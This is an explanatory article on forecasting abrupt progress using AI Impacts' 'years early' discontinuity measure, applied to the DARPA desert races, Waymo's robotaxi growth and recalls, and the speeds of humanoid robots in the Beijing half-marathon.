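# Forecasting sudden performance gains in robots and autonomous vehicles from earlier progress

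## What counts as a sudden gain in a robot's performance?

In March 2004, the best driverless vehicle in a race run by DARPA, the US military research agency, covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert. In the agency's October 2005 race, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course (DARPA, 2006). The winning time in Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots fell from 2:40:42 in 2025 to 50:26 in 2026, according to the Associated Press report *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record* (WYSU, 2026). Could anyone have predicted either improvement from earlier results?

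Defining a sudden gain requires a performance measure, a forecast based on its past values, and a rule for how far a result must exceed that forecast. It also requires agreement on whose performance is being measured, because a person may be steering the robot.

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts on its task without a person steering it. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) similarly defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. It classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. People may still set an autonomous machine's goal. In the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the machine receives its mission from an operator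 or another system and then carries it out. When a person steers a machine remotely, the result reflects that person's perception and judgement as well as the machine's mechanical abilities.

DARPA's rules required robots to be fully autonomous at all times, but Beijing's did not. About 40% of the robots in Beijing's 2026 race navigated autonomously. A remotely controlled robot finished first, in 48:19, but the title went to a robot that finished in 50:26, because it steered itself and the scoring favoured autonomy. The race therefore produced different times for the fastest humanoid and the fastest autonomous humanoid, and anyone extending either record has to use the same category throughout.

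Each of those two descriptions is a metric, a quantity that an observer tracks over time. Other common metrics in robotics are average speed, distance covered and share of tasks completed. A trend is a pattern in a metric's past values that an observer could extend into the future, such as a gain of a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. A forecast can draw on more than a trend. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook from OTexts, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available, including historical data and knowledge of coming events. The textbook distinguishes forecasts from goals, which are what people would like to happen. A robot maker's announced launch date may be a forecast or a goal.

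### Measuring a step in years

AI Impacts, a research group, built a measure of sudden progress while it collected historical cases to judge whether artificial intelligence might advance abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and measures it by how many years early the progress came:

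years early = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed since the last value

In the group's own example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the development came 95 years early.

The same number is also the error in the forecast date. Someone extending the old trend line would have expected 800 units a century after the last measurement, but that level was reached after five years, 95 years earlier than forecast.

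Subtracting the elapsed years keeps a return to the earlier trend from counting as a sudden gain. Suppose a robot's record range rises by 2 km a year to 14 km, nobody beats it for five years, and then a new machine covers 24 km. The extra 10 km equals five years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the formula gives zero. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* applies this rule even to a hundred years of stagnation followed by a hundred years' worth of progress at once.

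AI Impacts calculates the past rate as the average change between the first and last values of whatever stretch of the record seems to form one trend, rather than fitting a line through all the points. Where growth looks exponential, meaning a roughly constant percentage each year, it does the same calculation with the logarithms of the values.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals between 10 and 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. The 95-year example is therefore moderate, but close to large. Researchers also judge how clear the earlier trend was. If the past values are few or scattered, a new value will often miss any particular line through them, and missing it by twenty years may mean little. A discontinuity is robust only when a researcher judges that the new value clearly departs from an established trend. AI Impacts acknowledges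 that this judgement is subjective, but relying on size alone would give noisy records far too much weight.

### Patterns that resemble a step

Several other patterns can produce the same headline as a discontinuity. The series below are invented, with one value a year.

| Pattern | Yearly values | Value tested | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 10, 12, 14, 16, 50, 52, 54 | 50 | 16 |
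| Fast steady growth | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 | 160 | 0, on an exponential trend |
| Acceleration | 10, 12, 14, 16, 22, 28, 34 | 22 | 2 |
| First entry | no earlier value, then 50 | 50 | undefined |
| Surprise from not looking | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 50 | 0 |

Fast exponential growth can add more in its latest year than in all earlier years combined without surprising anyone who knows the doubling time. Computer chess is a real, though slower, example of steady growth. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of the AI Impacts cases by one of their main researchers, describes the best programs' ratings as so smooth that a value four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out.

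Acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. In the table, the gain in the first faster year comes only two years early, which is too little to call a step, but a forecaster who keeps using the old rate will underestimate performance every year from then on. After a single step, the old rate is still a good guide if the forecaster starts from the new level. Land speed records came close to pure acceleration. Around the time of the first jet-propelled car, the rate rose from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year, but no single record came more than ten years early when measured against one linear trend across all the records.

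A sudden jump and a faster rate of progress can also occur together. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance. AI Impacts counts this as a 140-year discontinuity, and progress then sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year. When a jump happens, nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether faster progress will follow, so AI Impacts changes its estimate of the trend only after two jumps in a row.

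AI Impacts measures a discontinuity only when there are at least two earlier values, because a single value doesn't show a trend. The 2004 desert race and the 2025 robot half-marathon were each the first of their kind, so the famous improvement that followed each race has only one earlier result to compare with. The race results alone are therefore not enough to calculate how many years of progress at the earlier rate each improvement represents.

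The winning average speed in the half-marathon rose by a factor of about 3.2 in a year, but how sudden that gain was depends on the missing rate of earlier progress. The 2026 result would be about 11 years early, a moderate discontinuity, if humanoid running speed had been growing by 10% a year beforehand, but only about eight months early if it had been doubling every year.

A related record can sometimes replace the missing one. When AI Impacts examined the *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, it had no long series for the world's largest ships, but it had one for Royal Navy warships and knew that a recent warship had been the largest ship afloat. Since the overall record can never be below the navy's, the overall trend could not have been much steeper than the navy's. This was enough to show that the *Great Eastern* was far above the overall trend. Speeds of earlier humanoids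 outside the race, or distances from earlier trials of driverless vehicles, might be used in the same way, but only if the conditions are similar enough to compare.

Steady progress can also surprise someone who wasn't watching. The final series in the table rose by the same amount every year, but an observer who last checked it at 10 will be astonished to see 50. Records of earlier progress may also be missing. AI Impacts suspects that its own ignorance of earlier machines explains why two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like discontinuities of over a thousand years each in cotton cleaned per person per day. Robotics has a similar problem wherever companies keep test results private. If the public sees only occasional demonstrations, performance will appear to jump at each one, even if it improved gradually in between.

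### Why the size depends on the measurement

Whether a technology counts as a sudden gain can depend on the metric. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was a 2,085-year discontinuity in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, and Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have travelled faster by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of that energy.

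The size of a sudden gain can depend on whether a race result is recorded as a time or a speed. Suppose a robot covers 20 km in 200 minutes, then 180, then 160 in successive years, and then in 80 the year after. The time had been falling by 20 minutes a year, so a fall of 80 minutes is four years of progress in one, and the result is 3 years early. The speed had risen from 6 to 7.5 km/h in two years and then jumped to 15 km/h, which is ten years of progress in one, or 9 years early. The two figures differ because a straight line in minutes is a curve in kilometres per hour. Measured against an exponential trend, the result is about 5 years early in either unit, because the logarithm of a quantity and the logarithm of its inverse differ only in sign.

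AI Impacts guarded against this when it examined AlexNet, a neural network known for its success in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It tried the error rate, its inverse and its logarithm, and on none of them did it find a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The record before AlexNet covered only two years, so this is weaker evidence of smooth progress than the chess ratings are.

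The shape of the assumed trend can matter even more. AI Impacts generally assumes either a straight line or exponential growth, favours exponential growth in doubtful cases, and does not search for better-fitting curves. Against an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the warship series fits a hyperbola better, which is a curve that steepens towards infinite size at a finite date, and against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. The analyst also chooses where the trend begins. Land speed has no discontinuity above ten years when one line covers the whole record, but it has four, of between 12 and 25 years, when the analyst divides the record into several lines.

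A figure such as "11 years early" is incomplete without the metric and the trend behind it. The choice of metric and trend can change the result, though it doesn't let an analyst get whatever answer they want from any data. A jump that appears under several reasonable choices deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single choice.

Sparse sampling also enlarges jumps. If the acceleration in the table is recorded only every third year, the values are 10, 16 and 34, and the 34 is 6 years ahead of the earlier trend. In the yearly record, no value was more than 2 years ahead. AI Impacts found an extreme case in European book production, where the data had values only every fifty or hundred years, so a result a century ahead of the trend is not very surprising. Annual robot races provide more frequent data, but each result still combines a year of engineering progress.

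### Whether, when and how large

A discontinuity is a departure from the past trend of one metric, but other evidence may still have pointed to it, as in a case Grace describes. The first intercontinental missile, tested in 1957, represented about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate in the speed of sending a military payload across the Atlantic. Anyone extending the record of ships and aircraft would have missed it. Yet rockets had been gaining speed faster than planes, and an unpowered projectile needs roughly 7,000 knots to cover the shortest transatlantic distance, many times the speed of the record-holding aircraft, so the first rocket able to make the crossing would have to beat the record by a wide margin.

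The missile example involves three forecasts that people often confuse: whether a step would come, how large it would be, and when it would happen. Because rockets outpaced planes, a forecaster could infer that a step would come, and could work out its minimum size from physics. The timing depended on how soon rockets would reach the necessary speed, which a forecaster had to estimate by extending a different trend, with the usual uncertainty.

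In the spring of 2025, a forecaster could have estimated the chance that the next winner of the Beijing race would at least halve the winning time, the first year in which a robot would finish within an hour, or the likely winning time if a large improvement came. Each estimate needs its own test, because a forecaster could have been nearly certain of a large improvement but named the wrong year, or named the right year but missed the winning time by half an hour.

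The evidence also differs. The frequency of past jumps in comparable records helps forecast whether a jump will come, but it helps little in forecasting when. A smooth curve gives a date for any chosen level of performance, but it can't show a jump unless someone builds one into it. *What Can Be Forecast?*, a textbook chapter, ties predictability to how well people understand the contributing factors and how much unexplained variability remains, and both can differ between parts of a single event. When the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month of use, it was fairly clear that another working cable would again carry messages days faster than mail ships. But the next working cable came eight years later, mostly because the project lacked support, and in the last of those years a cable broke in mid-ocean.

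## How did driverless vehicles get from the 2004 desert race to the robotaxis of 2026?

DARPA's 2004 desert race was the first of its kind, so any forecast based on a trend had to use data from other kinds of automated driving. The two candidates were long highway trips with a researcher on board and slow, military-funded off-road prototypes.

### Driving research before 2004

In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon University researchers crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer steered for about 98% of the 2,850 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brake. The same year Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich sent a Mercedes saloon from Munich to Denmark, a trip of more than 1,600 km. The car controlled its own steering, accelerator and brakes and reached about 175 km/h. Its longest stretch without help from the safety driver was 158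 km.

Both groups measured how much of a trip the computer could handle, with a person correcting each failure so that the trip could continue. In DARPA's race nobody could help, so a vehicle's run ended at the first failure it couldn't recover from. The American trip looks much less complete by that standard, because researchers steered for the remaining 2%, about 50 miles, and any of the moments when they took the wheel might have ended a race. The Munich group's 98 miles is closer to what DARPA measured, but it was on motorways, which have painted lanes, smooth surfaces and gentle bends.

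The military prototypes could drive off-road, but too slowly. By 2002, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* (2005), more than a decade of military-funded research had produced only a few "slow and clumsy" machines. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains that research groups were working on finding routes through difficult terrain, which took a lot of computing, and assumed that faster chips would bring higher speeds later. If speed had doubled every two years along with chip performance, a robot moving at 2 mph would have needed about six years to reach 15 mph, the lowest average speed that DARPA considered useful to the military.

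DARPA got around that trend by giving the vehicles a dense list of GPS positions to follow, so they didn't have to work out where to go, only how to stay on the track and avoid obstacles at speed. The old speeds were little help in forecasting performance on this easier task. Neither line of research had produced a data series for how far a vehicle could drive off-road at speed before it got stuck, which decided the race. A careful forecaster might have guessed that the best vehicle would cover less than the 98 miles of the motorway drive, but had no trend from which to estimate how much less.

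### Seven miles in March 2004

The 142-mile course ran from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. DARPA offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to finish within 10 hours, which meant averaging at least 14.2 mph. It received 106 applications, invited 25 teams to a qualifying event and approved 15 vehicles to race. Two withdrew before the start, and four more failed to leave the starting area, including one that circled the wrong way and one that hit a wall.

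The other nine stopped between mile 0.2 and mile 7.4. The first few miles were a flat dirt road with narrow gates. After mile 4, according to Popular Science's *DARPA’s Debacle in the Desert*, the course began to climb Daggett Ridge on a narrow, rocky track with tight switchbacks and a cliff on one side. Four vehicles reached the climb, but none made it over the ridge.

Sandstorm, a Humvee converted by Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, went farthest. At mile 7.4 (accounts vary from 7.3 to 7.5), it took a switchback too sharply, got stuck on the edge of the road and caught fire. SciAutonics II, a dune buggy, ran into an embankment at mile 6.7. Digital Auto Drive's pickup paused on DARPA's order at mile 6.0 to let a tow truck pass, then couldn't get past a football-sized rock. The Golem Group's pickup stopped on a steep hill at mile 5.2 with its engine running, because its computer didn't apply enough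 throttle.

That distance depended heavily on luck. Sandstorm had rolled over in a test ten days earlier, and its team believed the sensors never fully recovered. On race morning the team's planning software projected a 13-hour run, so the team raised the planned speeds and cut the safety margins to finish in under 10. Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come* puts the steering error at six inches at the bend where the run ended. Popular Science adds that only one more switchback separated the vehicle from 15 miles of easier driving. With slightly better steering at that bend, the 2004 record might have been about 22 miles.

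### 132 miles in October 2005

DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and received 195 applications, 35 of them from returning teams. Its staff visited 118 teams, put 43 through an eight-day qualifying event and chose 23 finalists.

Stanford University's Stanley, a converted Volkswagen Touareg, was the fastest of the five finishers. It finished in 6:53:58, averaging 19.1 mph, according to Vision Systems Design's *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge*. Sandstorm came second, less than 12 minutes slower, ahead of the Red Team's other Humvee, H1ghlander, and the Gray Team's car from Louisiana. TerraMax, a military truck of about 15 tons, finished fifth but exceeded the 10-hour limit. DARPA stopped it at sunset after about 80 miles and let it complete the route the next day.

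Kurjanowicz (2006), in *Foreword for Journal of Field Robotics*, says that 22 of the 23 finalists travelled farther than the best vehicle of 2004. The official results confirm only 21, because DARPA lists distances in whole miles. It credits the 22nd vehicle with 7 miles, so the actual distance could be slightly more or less than the 7.4 miles Sandstorm travelled in 2004.

Eleven teams reached the final in both years. The table gives the longer distance where a team entered two vehicles. A zero means the vehicle failed in the starting area.

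| Team | Miles in 2004 | Miles in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team | 7.4 | 132 |
| SciAutonics | 6.7 | 16 |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | 26 |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | 22 |
| Caltech | 1.3 | 8 |
| TerraMax | 1.2 | 132 |
| CIMAR | 0.45 | 14 |
| ENSCO | 0.2 | 81 |
| Axion Racing | 0 | 66 |
| Virginia Tech | 0 | 44 |
| CajunBot | 0 | 17 |

Every one of these teams improved, so the gain didn't come from a single exceptional newcomer. But the 2004 results were almost useless for predicting which teams would do well in 2005, since the rank correlation between the two columns is about zero. TerraMax backed away from some bushes at mile 1.2 in 2004 but finished the course in 2005, while SciAutonics fell from second place to 16th. Eleven teams is a small sample, and most of the 2004 distances are so short that one mistake on a corner could decide the order.

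Better evidence was available shortly before the second race. In May 2005 DARPA's staff watched each vehicle make three runs on a standard course of about 200 metres. DARPA reports that the scores correlated well with performance in the race, as did the results of the qualifying event. Stanford's team had been testing a complete prototype since December 2004, and its vehicle, Stanley, had driven many hundreds of miles by itself by the time the team wrote its technical paper. The teams had watched the improvement build up for months before the public saw it all at once in the October race.

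### How comparable the two races are

In both races, DARPA required full autonomy, set a 10-hour limit, and gave teams the route only a few hours before the start, but other conditions changed.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Course length | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million |
| Preparation time | about 13 months after DARPA's first conference for competitors | 19 months after the first race |
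| GPS positions supplied | about 2,000, or one every 375 feet | 2,935, or one every 237 feet |
| Main mountain section | begins after mile 4 | near the finish |
| Finalists | 15, of which 2 withdrew | 23 |
| Best distance | 7.4 miles | 132 miles, by five vehicles |

The position of the mountains affects the comparison between the 2004 and 2005 races most. A vehicle that couldn't handle a mountain road scored about 7 miles in 2004, but could have scored more than 100 in 2005. DARPA made the second course progressively harder, starting on a dry lake bed and ending at Beer Bottle Pass, a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side. But the second course wasn't easier in every way. It had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees, and according to the Wikipedia article *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*, the 2004 course had more climbing but far fewer curves.

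Some teams complained after the first race that DARPA should have run it in the opposite direction. Popular Science points out that they would then have met silt beds and another steep ridge about 12 miles from Primm. Those obstacles and Sandstorm's near miss suggest a rough correction: under kinder conditions, the best vehicle of 2004 might have covered 12 to 22 miles. The gain in distance would then have been a factor of 6 to 11 rather than 18, which is still very large for 19 months. Even that range may be too low, since the 2005 finishers reached the end of the course before anything stopped them.

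Results improved much less between the 2004 and 2005 qualifying events than between the races themselves. In 2004, 8 of 21 teams completed a 1.4-mile test course. In 2005, 23 of 43 teams completed a 2.5-mile course at least once, with three or more attempts each. The share of successful teams rose from 38% to 53%, even though the 2005 course was longer and included a tunnel with no GPS signal. Small improvements in reliability over a short distance compound over a long one, so results improve far more in a 132-mile race than in a short test.

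Average speed is a poorer metric for comparing the races because the teams partly chose it. According to Scientific American, the Red Team's leader set target times of 7.0 hours for Sandstorm and 6.3 hours for H1ghlander in 2005. Sandstorm finished within a few minutes of its target. The team had also planned to beat the 10-hour limit in 2004, with a vehicle that could drive at 22 mph. Speed was already sufficient by then, and the change over the next 19 months was in how long a vehicle could keep going without a serious mistake. DARPA judged that all the 2005 vehicles were mechanically capable of finishing and called the competition largely a software race.

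### Traffic enters the race in 2007

The only other traffic on the desert courses was rival entries and DARPA's own vehicles. For its third race, the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA built a mock city in Victorville, California, where vehicles had to handle moving traffic and obey California's driving rules. According to DARPA (2014), six of the 11 finalists completed the course. Tartan Racing, led by Carnegie Mellon, won the $2 million prize on points for time and correct driving, and Stanford's car came second.

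The share of finalists completing the course rose from none in 2004 to 22% in 2005 and 55% in 2007. The 2007 result can't extend the earlier trend, because driving in city traffic tests different abilities from driving a desert track. It does show that engineers could carry much of their progress over to a harder problem within two years. To someone watching in 2007, driverless taxis might have seemed only a few years away.

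### From demonstrations to a taxi service

Google started its driverless car project in 2009 and spun it off as Waymo in 2017. By July 2018 its cars had covered eight million miles on public roads, nearly always with a safety driver ready to take over. California gave Waymo permission to test without one that autumn, and the company opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo did not reach one million miles with no human driver until early 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Waymo marks 1 million miles with ‘no human driver on public roads’* (2023). The eight million earlier miles, like the cross-country trip of 1995, measured how well the computer drove with a person there to correct it.

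Accidents stopped two of Waymo's competitors. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspended its tests. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her along the road. Cruise lost its California permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have a permit to test with a safety driver, down from a peak of 58, and six have a permit to test without one.

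Freeways came last for Waymo, which began offering driverless rides on them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, 16 years after the project started. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov as saying that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master."

Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service that collected the company's published figures, its fleet drove 6 million driverless miles a week in late November 2026, up from 3.9 million in the second quarter. Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in November and ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California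 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its US rivals Zoox and Tesla are still far behind in scale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

Weekly rides rose tenfold in 22 months, and the intermediate figures fit a straight line better than an exponential curve. Rides rose by 200,000 in the 11 months to April 2025 and by 250,000 in the next 11. An exponential trend through the first and last of these points would have reached almost 1.2 million rides a week by November 2026, while a straight line would have reached about 660,000. Waymo still says only "over half a million", and FutureSearch estimates between 550,000 and 700,000. These numbers measure the size of the business, which can grow when a company buys more cars and opens in more cities, even if each car drives no better than before.

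### How safely the cars drive

Crash rates per mile are a better guide to driving performance. On 24 September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

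Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. That implies its vehicles had about 185 such crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1,025 over the same distance, or one every 260,000 miles.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, using its own estimate of how often people crash on comparable roads. Its researchers published an earlier version in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in 2025. That study covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Peer review checks the method, but it doesn't make the study independent of Waymo. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the US average of slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three or four in 270 million miles.

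Even if the true advantage is much smaller than Waymo's estimate, the cars have become good at ordinary city driving. Yet on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

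The ban followed two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone. Incidents like these don't appear in injury statistics, so a fleet can have an excellent crash record and still behave in ways a regulator won't accept.

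### Why public service took so much longer

The improvement between the 2004 and 2005 desert races took 19 months. After the 2005 race, it took 15 years for a driverless taxi service to open to the public in one city and 20 years for one to offer freeway rides, which Waymo has since suspended. Taxis took longer partly because every car has to work on every trip, whereas a race needs only one vehicle to do well once. The 2005 race was a great success with five finishers out of 23, but a taxi service could not stay in business if its cars failed to complete 78% of their trips.

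A mistake in the race usually meant only that a team lost, because DARPA closed the area around the route and a crew with an emergency stop switch followed each vehicle. On a public road, a mistake can kill someone, and a single accident can end a programme, as the cases of Uber and Cruise show. Companies also needed permits and money, and had to prepare each new city. But these obstacles would not have held them back for so long if the cars had been able to handle everything they met on the road.

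Many of the situations that driverless cars couldn't handle are rare. Waymo's recall filings, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), list 11 occasions between 1 October and 9 November 2026 when its cars entered closed freeway lanes. If the fleet drove between 3.9 and 6 million miles a week then, this was one incident for every 2 to 3 million miles. Waymo equates 270 million miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, so that is roughly one incident every two or three lifetimes. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, since the fleet did much of its driving on city streets.

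A race is far too short to reveal failures that rare. The 23 finalists of 2005 together drove about 1,100 miles, so a failure that happens once every 2 million miles had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of occurring during the race. The million driverless miles that Waymo had completed by early 2023 would probably not have included one either. A fleet that drives 6 million miles a week would have about three a week. Reported failures can therefore increase even as the cars improve, because more cars are on the road.

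There are also many different kinds of rare situation. Waymo's recalls and suspensions since late 2025 have involved several that have little in common:

- **School buses.** The Austin school district listed 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.
- **Floods.** In April 2026 an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. The software could slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive in anyway.
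- **Hand signals.** In May 2026 a car correctly stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle.
- **Power cuts.** Robotaxis came to a stop during a power failure in San Francisco, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* recalls.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and still often fail to understand the context. A human driver may never have seen an officer disappear behind a lorry, but knows that the order to stop still applies. If Riggs is right, practice on one unusual situation won't necessarily help an automated vehicle with the next. The results of Waymo's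 software fixes give his view some support. Austin's school district reported at least five more violations after Waymo had updated its software for school buses. In November 2026 federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

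Waymo's problems in construction zones followed the same course. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed work areas, recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June to change their software, and returned to freeways in July, according to the timeline in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Four months later the cars were entering closed lanes again. California says it will lift the ban when Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

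## How did humanoid robots come to run three times faster within a year?

Running robots have a much shorter public record than driverless vehicles. Before the first Beijing half-marathon in April 2025, the best-documented results came from Cassie, a two-legged research robot invented at Oregon State University. Cassie had no cameras, and its knees bent like an ostrich's. In 2021 it covered 5 km on the university's campus in 53 minutes 3 seconds, including about six and a half minutes of resets after two falls (Oregon State University, *Cassie the robot*). In May 2022 it set a Guinness World Record for 100 metres, according to Lundeberg's *Bipedal robot achieves Guinness World Record in 100 metres* (2022).

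Most later results come from two annual events in Beijing, the half-marathon in April and the World Humanoid Robot Games in August. Three machines matter most:

- Tiangong Ultra, from X-Humanoid, a government-backed institute in Beijing
- H1, from the Hangzhou company Unitree
- Lightning, from the smartphone maker Honor, which some reports call Flash or D1

| Date | Event | Robot | Time | Average speed (m/s) | Steering |
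|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 5 km | Cassie | 53:03 | 1.57 | apparently by a person |
| May 2022 | 100 m | Cassie | 24.73 s | 4.04 | not stated |
| April 2025 | Half-marathon | Tiangong Ultra | 2:40:42 | 2.19 | followed a person |
| August 2025 | 1,500 m | H1 | 6:34.40 | 3.80 | remote control |
| August 2025 | 400 m | H1 | 1:28.03 | 4.54 | remote control |
| August 2025 | 100 m, first across the line | H1 | 22.08 s | 4.53 | remote control |
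| August 2025 | 100 m, title winner | Tiangong Ultra | 21.50 s after weighting, about 26.9 s on the clock | 3.72 | autonomous |
| April 2026 | Half-marathon | Lightning | 50:26 | 6.97 | autonomous |
| August 2026 | 1,500 m | Tiangong Ultra | 2:21.64 | 10.59 | not stated |
| August 2026 | 400 m | Tiangong Ultra | 38.15 s | 10.49 | not stated |
| August 2026 | 100 m | Tiangong Ultra | 8.64 s | 11.57 | not stated |

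The Beijing government published the half-marathon results in *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) and *Who is Winner?* (2026), and most of the latest Games results in *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) adds the 400 m time. Oitzman's *Inaugural World Humanoid Robot Games step into the spotlight* (2025) gives H1's times over 400 m and 1,500 m.

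Jumping improved even more. The winning standing high jump rose from 0.96 m in 2025 to 2.88 m in 2026, and the best long jump rose from 1.25 m to over 7 m, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026). The gain in height overstates the mechanical improvement, because the height of a jump is proportional to the square of take-off speed, so tripling the height takes only about 1.7 times the speed. Neither event has a result from before 2025, so there is no earlier trend to show how many years early these jumps came.

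Makers also announced speeds between the events. The figures below are the makers' own claims, except the last, which comes from Chinese media reports of a practice run.

| Date | Robot | Claimed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H1 | top speed of 3.3 m/s |
| April 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | top speed of 3.3 m/s, double its earlier 1.7 m/s |
| August 2025 | H1 | top speed of 5 m/s |
| April 2026 | H1 | peak of 10 m/s in a 100 m test |
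| April 2026 | H1 | 1.9 km in 4:13, an average of 7.5 m/s, without a person steering |
| August 2026 | Lightning | 100 m in 9.32 s, an average of 10.7 m/s |

### How early the half-marathon result came

Cassie's 5 km is the closest substitute for the missing earlier half-marathon. It took place about 3.73 years before the first Beijing race, and Lightning's win came one year after that race. On an exponential trend, the formula for years early gives:

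yearly growth = ln(2.19 ÷ 1.57) ÷ 3.73 = 0.089, or about 9% a year

years early = ln(6.97 ÷ 2.19) ÷ 0.089 − 1 = about 12

On a linear trend it gives:

yearly gain = (2.19 − 1.57) ÷ 3.73 = 0.166 m/s

years early = (6.97 − 2.19) ÷ 0.166 − 1 = about 28

Someone extending the exponential or linear trend line in April 2025 would have forecast a winning time of about 2:27 or 2:29 for the following year. The exponential line reaches Lightning's speed in 2038 and the linear one in 2054. By either line, the jump falls in the range that AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity.

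The discontinuity is not robust, though, because two points always fit a line perfectly, so they can't show how widely results scatter around it. One point also came from Cassie, which ran 5 km on one battery charge, and the other from Tiangong Ultra, which ran more than four times as far on three batteries. Crowe observed in *Watch a Cassie bipedal robot complete a 5K* (2021) that a person appeared to be controlling Cassie. In Beijing, a man with a signalling device on his back ran ahead of Tiangong Ultra so that it could copy his movements, according to Fortune's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025).

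Small changes to either data point can change the estimate a lot. If the clock had stopped while Cassie's team reset the robot after its falls, Cassie's speed would have been 1.79 m/s. The earlier trend would then have been flatter, and Lightning's result would have come more than 20 years ahead of the exponential line instead of 12.

The choice of 2025 result matters even more. Only six teams finished that race, and Humanoid Guide's *The Race That Wasn't About Speed* lists the runner-up at 3:37:50, almost an hour behind Tiangong Ultra. The runner-up averaged 1.61 m/s, hardly faster than Cassie. If Tiangong Ultra had not raced, the earlier trend would have been almost flat, and Lightning's result would have been a large discontinuity, arriving about 200 years earlier than expected from that trend.

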